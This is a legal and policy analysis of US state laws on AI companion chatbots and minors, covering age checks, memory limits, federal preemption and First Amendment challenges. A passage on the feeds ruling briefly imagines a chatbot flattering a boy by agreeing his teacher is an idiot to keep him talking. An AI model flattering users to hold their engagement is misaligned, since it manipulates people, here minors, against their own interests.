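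| ChatGPT age prediction (January 2026) | Worldwide, except the EU | EU planned for the following weeks |
| Meta suspends its characters for teenagers (announced January 2026) | Worldwide | New version promised |
| JanitorAI age checks (April 2026) | Australia and Brazil | United Kingdom in June |
| Meta alerts parents about distress in AI chats (July 2026) | United States, Britain, Australia and Canada | No state differences announced |
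| ChatGPT for Teens (August 2026) | Worldwide, except Australia | Australia expected on 8 September |

Character.AI's chief executive said its age checks would start in the United States and reach other countries over the next few months, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). It also reported that users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand were still seeing no checks that November. An undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes users simply entering their date of birth. So the company was willing to treat American teenagers more strictly than others for a while, but it didn't distinguish between teenagers in California and Texas.

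KSL's *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* reports that the suspension covered all of Meta's apps. Adults kept their access, according to Oreskovic's *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (2026). Meta therefore divided its users by age rather than location.

OpenAI adjusts for foreign rules when it has to. It launched age prediction globally in January, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), but OpenAI said it delayed the EU launch "to account for regional requirements". In Italy, users who want to prove their age may have to provide both a selfie and an identity document. OpenAI lists no comparable difference for any U.S. state. Its teen version launched everywhere except Australia, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts*.

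Most of these changes don't fit the California effect, even though the companies treated all Americans alike. In Bradford's account, a company first changes its product to satisfy a strict regulator and then extends the change to everyone else. But most of these changes went beyond any U.S. chatbot law then in force, so the companies weren't extending a Californian requirement to other states.

The crisis protocols that Pi and JanitorAI published to comply with California's law fit the theory much better. They are a small example of a state rule spreading, because an operator that has put a protocol online has little reason to hide it from people in other states.

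The lack of announced state versions is also weak evidence about what companies will do in the future. Most of SB 243's duties are cheap to meet, and the formula predicts that companies will apply such duties everywhere. An operator could also vary its chatbot by state without announcing it. Testers could check by sending the same messages from teenagers' accounts in Oakland and Dallas, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

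### Shared behaviour and remaining differences

| Behaviour with minors | What state laws require | Products in early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referring users in crisis to help | All twelve companion laws | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all have referrals | Converged, though referrals sometimes fail |
| Identifying itself as AI | All twelve, at different intervals | ChatGPT and Gemini have protections; timing is mostly unpublished | Converged on the message but not the timing |
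| Avoiding sexual role-play | Most states restrict explicit content | OpenAI and Meta have rules against it; xAI's protections are less clear | Mostly converged among large assistants |
| Admitting minors | No companion law bans all use by minors | OpenAI admits teenagers, Google also admits younger children, Anthropic excludes minors | Differs |
| Alerting parents to a crisis | Not yet required; one of two options in California from July 2027 | OpenAI and Meta send alerts | Differs |
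| Checking age | Colorado, California and New York from January 2027 | Prediction, outside checks or a confirmation box | Differs |
| Giving opinions and flattery | New York bans both from January 2027 | No New York version announced | Not yet tested |
| Remembering personal matters | Limits from January 2027 in New York and July 2027 in California | ChatGPT for Teens includes memory | Not yet tested |
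| Limiting daily use by default | California from July 2027 | ChatGPT relies on reminders and optional quiet hours | Not yet tested |

The behaviours that have converged cost companies little and are hard to oppose in public. The untested behaviours affect how useful a chatbot is and how often teenagers return to it, so companies have more reason to limit them to the states that require them.

A rule for children can also affect adults. If companies comply with Washington's and Connecticut's rule against chatbots claiming to be human by training their models, characters in an adult's role-play in Florida may admit more readily that they are software.

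### When state rules conflict

Most differences between state laws are of degree, and a company can handle them by following the strictest version. For example, some states require notices hourly for minors, and others require them every three hours. Eichen and Leong report that Hawaii and Oregon also require the notice to suggest a break. California does too, until the end of December. A message at the start and every hour that tells a minor "This is AI, not a person. Consider taking a break" would meet the timing and content requirements in all of these states.

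Hawaii, with fewer than 1.5 million people, already requires the hourly notice and the suggestion of a break. If a company used that schedule nationally, Hawaii's law would shape how its chatbot treats users across the country. But the law covers only chatbots designed to simulate a relationship, so a general assistant may not have to follow it even in Hawaii.

A permanent on-screen label would be less annoying than a pop-up, and six states, including Colorado and Connecticut, accept such a label for minors. Washington requires repeated notices, so a company that relied on the label in every state would break Washington's rule. It could show both the label and the notices, but this would add some clutter.

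Five states, including Colorado and Hawaii, add a test of "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, which falls between California's "actual knowledge" and Oregon's "reason to believe." A national company could again take the strictest approach and apply its teen rules whenever it has reasonably good evidence that a user is a minor. More adults would then be placed under those rules.

Memory is harder because the states disagree about who should control it. Colorado lets minors decide whether a chatbot retains earlier conversations, California will generally leave that choice to a parent, and New York gives it to neither. To satisfy all three with a single teen version, a company would have to remove personal memory from it.

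Even removing memory could cause a problem in Oregon and Connecticut, where an operator's crisis duties continue after the first referral. If a girl in Portland mentions suicide on Monday and again on Wednesday, an operator that has removed memory may treat Wednesday's message as her first. There is no conflict if she repeats herself in the same conversation. Oregon's law doesn't clearly extend the duty across separate conversations, but a careful operator would still want to remember Monday's message.

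New York's rule makes the chatbot forget, while Oregon's duty is easier to meet if it remembers, so no rule is simply the strictest. Bradford predicts that the most stringent regulator prevails, but that doesn't settle which rule a company should apply nationally. Separate versions for each state would avoid the problem, because New York's law doesn't cover a child in Oregon. The more the states conflict in this way, the stronger the case for separate versions.

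### Small operators and open models

A small company can easily spend more on a second version of its app than that version saves. Suppose turning memory off everywhere would lose the company $100,000 a year, and a quarter of that loss would come from the states with the rule. Turning memory off only in those states would save $75,000 a year. If a lawyer and an engineer cost more than that, the company is better off adopting one rule everywhere or no longer admitting minors.

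State laws could therefore have more national influence over small apps than over ChatGPT, if the small apps' developers comply. Some may ignore the laws because they think prosecutors won't notice. Others will hire an outside age-checking company and exclude everyone under 18, which is simpler than following twelve sets of rules for teenagers.

*AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that smaller companies that check ages may have weaker incentives to keep the data secure and might be tempted to use it for advertising. New York forbids that use and requires operators to delete the data, but an operator that checks ages nationally could apply the deletion rule only to New Yorkers.

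Openly released models are harder for states to regulate. Anyone can download one and run it on their own equipment, so its developer can't later add a break reminder or turn off memory. State laws generally put duties on operators, and Eichen and Leong note that Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska expressly protect a developer from liability when someone else builds an unlawful product on its model.

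This division makes sense when a company runs the app, because that company can add the missing safeguards. It doesn't help much when a 16-year-old downloads a model and writes her own boyfriend character on a laptop, because no company is running the service and she controls the instructions. The only protection that comes with the model is the caution its developer trained into it, and users with some technical skill can weaken that too.

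### A common floor or a patchwork?

MultiState argues that states may be moving towards a consensus on companion chatbots without help from Congress. Eichen and Leong likewise describe the laws as "more alike than they are different" and note that both Democratic-led and Republican-led legislatures have passed them. An operator can meet much of what the laws require with one product that identifies itself as AI, refers people in crisis to help and refuses sexual content to minors.

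Similar state laws don't show that every state copied California, because legislatures may have worked from the same company's draft. In September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Laws based on the same company's draft may also leave out the same things.

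Bradford describes a more benign reason for companies to lobby. A firm that has paid to meet a strict rule often wants its competitors to face the same rule. OpenAI's support for California's SB 1119 partly fits this pattern. O'Leary wrote that California could "set a strong standard" while the federal government had not acted. But OpenAI endorsed the bill before adopting the bill's limits on memory and daily use, so it was not asking rivals to match limits it had already adopted.

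Critics see a patchwork instead. Ambrose (2026) warned in August that nearly 100 state bills could complicate compliance and still fail to protect children. That report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and preferred parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes an "emerging regulatory patchwork", in which similar systems face different requirements from state to state.

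Counting bills exaggerates the patchwork of state rules, because companies don't have to comply with bills that fail. Differences between notice intervals are also less of a problem, since one schedule can cover them all. The patchwork argument is much stronger for age checks, memory and New York's limits on ordinary conversation, because applying the strict rule everywhere may make the product worse for some users, and the states disagree about what children need.

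For now, the behaviour that chatbots share across states is mainly what large companies had already adopted or could add cheaply. New York will provide the first serious test of whether an expensive rule spreads. In January, testers in Manhattan and Jersey City could use teenagers' accounts to tell ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend, then ask for advice in a new conversation the next day. If ChatGPT recalls the quarrel only in Jersey City, OpenAI will have changed it for New York rather than nationwide.

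## Could Congress, the president or the courts undo the state rules?

New York's new limits will change the chatbots teenagers use in January only if the state can still enforce them. Congress could override state chatbot laws by passing a federal one, and a court could block a law that violates the Constitution. President Donald Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but he can't cancel a state law by himself.

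### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can decide how much state law to displace. It can set a federal minimum, with duties that apply everywhere and that states can add stricter ones to, or a federal ceiling, which stops states from going further.

The table shows what would happen to some existing rules if Congress required every chatbot to tell users every three hours that it isn't human.

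| Existing rule | Federal minimum | Ceiling on disclosure rules | Ceiling on all rules about minors and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's hourly notice for minors | Survives | Displaced | Displaced |
| New York's ban on opinions | Survives | Survives | Displaced |
| California's default against memory | Survives | Survives | Displaced |
| A family's negligence suit | Survives | Survives | Depends on whether the ceiling covers general law |

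The exact wording of the federal law could decide these outcomes. If Congress displaced only state laws that "conflict" with its own, Washington State could argue that its hourly notice requirement survives, because an operator that gives notice every hour also gives it every three hours. If Congress displaced every state law that "relates to" the same subject, that argument would probably fail.

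### Trump's executive order

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order doesn't itself override any state law, as the National Law Review explains. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband programme. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs".

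The order protects child safety laws in only one place, where Trump asks two advisers to draft a federal AI law for Congress and tells them not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list and funding have no such exception. The Justice Department could sue California over SB 1119 without departing from the order, though the case would be unpopular.

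By 22 June, the Justice Department was the only agency that had met its deadline, according to a commentary published by the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The Commerce Department still hadn't published its list, which also delayed a plan for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard.

The task force's first success was against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, not a law about children. xAI sued to block the law in April. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Colorado has since revised the law. According to the commentary, the department relied on a private company to bring that case and would find it harder to sue alone. No company has brought a similar case against a companion chatbot law for the department to join.

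In July the FTC published its proposed policy statement, which Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, describes as carrying out Trump's instruction. FTC (2026) argues that companies may deceive consumers if they distort a model's output for undisclosed ideological reasons, and that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with this policy. Its example is Colorado's discrimination law. Comments closed on 31 July. The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, and EFF (2026) argues that the commission can't override state AI laws that Congress has left alone.

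Even if the FTC is right about its powers, its theory fits chatbot laws badly. A chatbot becomes more truthful when it tells a child it is software or stops praising a mediocre poem as a masterpiece. New York's ban on opinions fits the theory best because it could stop a chatbot from giving an honest judgement, although a chatbot that declines to judge a poem isn't lying about it.

The order may have influenced which bills states passed. A lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* expected it to push states towards narrower laws aimed at specific harms. By June that had roughly happened, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026). But the report also describes governors vetoing or derailing earlier, broader bills, which would have pushed states towards narrower laws even without Trump's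 order.

### Bills in Congress

Four federal bills deal with children and chatbots. The table draws on the ABA Journal for the GUARD Act and on the Future of Privacy Forum's late-August record for the other three.

| Bill | Sponsor | Rule on chatbots | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act (HR 7757) | Brett Guthrie, Republican | Tell all users every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Passed the House |
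| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Ted Cruz, Republican | Tell all users that the chatbot isn't human, among other duties | Passed a Senate committee |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Edward Markey, Democrat | Tell minors that the chatbot isn't human, among other duties | Passed a Senate committee |
| GUARD Act | Bipartisan | Ban companion chatbots for minors | Had not reached the Senate floor by spring 2026 |

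If one of these bills becomes law, its preemption clause could matter more to California and New York than its rules on chatbots. The KIDS Act's three-hour notice, for example, would add almost nothing in a state that already requires one. It would mostly help children in states without a chatbot law if states could still set stricter rules, but a clause that broadly barred stricter state rules could replace limits on romance, flattery and memory with only a notice.

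The GUARD Act would be stricter than any state companion law, since it would ban companions for all minors and no state law does. If Congress also barred states from going further than the Act, a state that wanted strict rules would lose little. The ban would, however, end teenagers' access to companions altogether.

Congress could also displace chatbot laws through a general AI law. Cruz tried in 2025 to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it 99–1. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower draft bill in June. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

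That draft would leave most chatbot laws in force. As quoted by WLF, it exempts laws of general application and state rules on offering or using an AI system, and chatbot laws mainly bind the companies that offer chatbots. Families could also keep suing for negligence. Rules that an operator can meet only by retraining its model would be harder cases. If New York's ban on flattery turned out to be such a rule, a company could argue that the state was regulating AI development.

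Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. If the KIDS Act hasn't become law, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House that Republicans no longer control.

This makes a broad ceiling less likely but doesn't rule one out. Trahan helped write the June draft, and another Democrat, Senator Maria Cantwell, supports a uniform national standard. Other Democrats are firmly opposed, including Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House commission on AI and denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A federal law would therefore need a compromise, perhaps strong rules for children in return for limits on other state AI laws.

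### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment restricts government control of speech, including speech to minors. If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, a state that regulates their content must usually show that its rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test, which lawyers call strict scrutiny. If the replies aren't speech, the state needs only a rational reason, and nearly any child safety law has one.

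Character Technologies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit, arguing that the First Amendment barred her claims because they challenged expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

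Conway's ruling was much narrower than a finding that chatbots have no free speech rights. She left the company free to make the argument again later, and she let it rely on its users' right to receive speech. Other judges don't have to follow her decision, which no appeals court reviewed because the case settled.

The users' right may be the companies' better argument, because it doesn't depend on whether software can speak. A girl has a right to read a novel even if its author is long dead. Bloomberg Government relays a warning that, without this protection, a government might allow chatbots to recognise only two genders. FIRE, a free speech group, argues that the state can no more punish misleading or harmful chatbot output than any other expression. A state's supporters can reply that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can respond to the girl and ask her not to leave.

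Conway let the product liability claims go ahead to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction could help states defend rules on age checks, memory and time limits as regulation of a product's design. Rules on flattery and opinions are harder to defend this way, because an operator breaks them through what the chatbot says.

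Two 2026 rulings on social media point in different directions on design rules. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day on social media by default. A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of the limit and thought the technology trade group NetChoice was likely to win its First Amendment challenge (Kalau, 2026). California's SB 1119 will set similar default limits for chatbots, so the Virginia ruling is a bad sign for it. But California can argue that an hour with one chatbot involves less speech than an hour on a platform carrying millions of people's posts.

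California did better in August, when a judge refused to block SB 976, its law on addictive social media feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the judge's reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's interests, not free speech. A flattering chatbot looks even more like a mirror. If it agrees with a boy that his teacher is an idiot because agreement keeps him talking, it is hard to identify anything the company wanted to express. But a company that has written pages of rules about when its model should disagree with users, as OpenAI has in its Model Spec, looks more like a newspaper with an editorial policy, so it may have a stronger free speech claim than a company without such rules.

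### Do age checks burden adults?

An operator that checks for children usually has to check adults too. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see this material and that the burden on adults was incidental to keeping it from minors. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

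The decision directly helps Georgia, which will require age checks before a chatbot opens sexually explicit features. It helps California less, because most conversations with a general assistant are lawful for a 15-year-old. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas preliminarily blocked the state's app store law, which required age checks for apps of every kind. He compared the law to requiring every bookstore to check every customer's age at the door.

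Other courts have been more receptive. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over a law that restricts minors' use of social media. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, strongly criticises the ruling and blames *Paxton* for encouraging age checks well beyond pornography. Some judges now accept much broader checks, although the Supreme Court didn't rule on those in *Paxton*.

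New York has a good answer to the bookstore comparison, which is that an adult there can use a plain chatbot without an age check and needs one only for features such as memory and opinions. But in *Paxton*, Texas was protecting children from pornography they had no right to see, while New York would restrict access to opinions. A 50-year-old would have to prove her age before a chatbot could give her an opinion on which of two novels is better.

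### Are the rules too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. In June, before New York's bill became law, CCIA (2026) objected that companies couldn't judge objectively when a reply contained flattery, used "matters personal to the user" or simulated companionship. It also warned that the bill could push minors towards foreign or underground companion chatbots, and asked the state to limit the protections to children under 13.

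New York's later amendments simplified one of these terms by banning all flattery, rather than only flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety. The broader ban is easier to understand but covers far more conversation, so a court could find the law clear and still conclude that it restricts too much speech. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether a sentence such as "That's a lovely poem" counts as flattery.

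Vague standards for age checks are already being challenged in court. In November, NetChoice sued Vermont over its law on online design for children, which requires "proportionate" age assurance. *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the law doesn't clearly define this requirement or protect a company that chooses one method over another. California's requirement to determine age "reasonably" is open to the same complaint until the state finishes its regulations.

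A company that challenges New York's whole law would also have to meet the test in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court held there that a challenger must weigh all of a law's applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. New York's list includes encouraging suicide and producing sexual content for minors, which few judges would want to legalise. A company would have a better chance if it challenged only the clause on opinions.

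Under *Moody*, a challenge to a doubtful law can also last for years. Masnick describes a June 2026 ruling in which a Florida judge called the state's 2021 social media law "literally impossible" to obey but still sent the case to trial. A preliminary order can suspend a law in the meantime, but since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, federal judges have had less power to protect anyone beyond the parties that sued. A trade group might win relief for its large members while a small character app outside the group still had to comply.

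### Can one state regulate the whole country's chatbots?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long read this as a limit on state laws that burden that commerce. Trump relies on this limit in his order, where he argues that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which pork producers challenged California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Farmers in other states raise most of the pork that Californians eat, and the producers said the law would force them to change farms across the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law, rejecting a near-automatic rule against state laws that have practical effects elsewhere and finding that California treated its own farmers no better than anyone else's. A challenger can still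 try to show that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but such claims seldom succeed.

Chatbot companies have a weaker case than the pork producers did. It is hard to tell from a piece of pork how large the pig's pen was, but a chatbot company can change a teenager's settings when she enters New York. New York also exempts conduct wholly outside the state. If OpenAI applies New York's rules in Ohio because one version is cheaper, it does so by choice. The states' memory rules conflict, but they don't force a company to break one law to obey another, because each law covers different children.

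None of the companion laws tries to control conversations outside its own state. The argument would be stronger against a law that did, for instance by requiring every operator with any local users to turn off memory for minors nationwide.

### The lawsuits so far

No company or trade group appears to have sued over a companion chatbot law by early December 2026. One reason may be that NetChoice often sues shortly before a law takes effect, and most of the strict chatbot laws haven't taken effect yet. Another is that OpenAI publicly supported SB 1119 and would find it awkward to call the law unconstitutional.

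NetChoice has been challenging social media laws instead. In November it sued New York over mental health warning labels, as Foster announced for the group in *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026), and Indiana over limits for under-16s, according to Focal News' *NetChoice Sues Indiana Over Social Media Restrictions for Minors* (2026). It is also challenging California's warning labels, which it says make companies a government "mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

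One of these suits could affect chatbots directly. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice is also trying to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, from which the state's chatbot law borrows its age-check rules. If a judge suspended those rules, the ban on unsafe features might remain in force while operators had no settled way to check who was an adult.

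The next table matches recent cases with the chatbot rules they most resemble.

| Law under challenge | Latest reported step | Closest chatbot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's social media time limit | Preliminarily blocked, February 2026 | California's session and daily limits |
| Ohio's social media restrictions | Appeals court sided with the state, June 2026 | Parental control over minors' accounts |
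| California's SB 976 on feeds | Judge refused to block it, August 2026 | SB 1119's age standard, borrowed from SB 976 |
| Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" | Judge refused to block it, September 2026 | Limits on sexual images |
| New York's warning labels | Suit filed, November 2026 | Notices that a chatbot is AI |
| Vermont's design law | Suit filed, November 2026 | Undefined standards for age checks |

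### Three rules before a judge

Of the states' rules, the one requiring a notice that says "You are talking to an AI" is the safest from a court challenge. Governments normally can't force anyone to deliver a message, but the Supreme Court applies a less strict test when a business must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. A notice that a chatbot isn't human clearly discloses that kind of fact.

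Social media warning labels are more vulnerable than AI notices because people disagree about what social media does to mental health. A court has already blocked Colorado's version, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. California's reminder to take a break falls between the two because it gives advice rather than stating a fact. FIRE objects even to the AI notices. A company could also cite doubts about whether hourly reminders work to argue that they are needlessly burdensome. Washington's requirement to stop a character from claiming to be human is more vulnerable than its on-screen notice because it restricts fiction between consenting adults.

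A ban on sexual content for minors is also likely to survive if it is limited mostly to explicit material. States have been able to keep such material from children since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), and *Paxton* reinforces that power. The case against Minnesota's ban on image "nudification" suggests how judges may weigh the harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge sided with the state "without hesitation" when he compared what each party stood to lose.

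Courts are more likely to strike down a state's limits on romantic content than its limits on sexual content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because a state can't create new categories of speech to keep from children. Connecticut's duty to prevent "any romantic" interaction could cover a chaste love story that a 16-year-old writes with a chatbot. The state's best defence is that it is regulating a child's simulated relationship with a chatbot, not love stories, but the law's wording doesn't distinguish between the two.

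New York's ban on personal opinions is the most vulnerable to a court challenge. It applies to opinions on any subject, even when a 17-year-old asks for one, and it gives most adults a reason to prove their age. The state would have to explain how a chatbot endangers a teenager by saying, for example, that a second verse is too long. It could argue that opinions make software seem like a person, which leads children to become attached to it. That is a plausible account of how dependence starts, but a judge applying strict scrutiny would ask why New York didn't target dependence directly, as California does.

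New York has the best chance of defending its clause on opinions if the judge agrees with Conway that a chatbot's words might not be speech. If the court decides they aren't speech, the state needs only a rational reason for the ban. Otherwise, the court will probably strike down the clause, and the companies could then use that ruling to challenge the ban on flattery.
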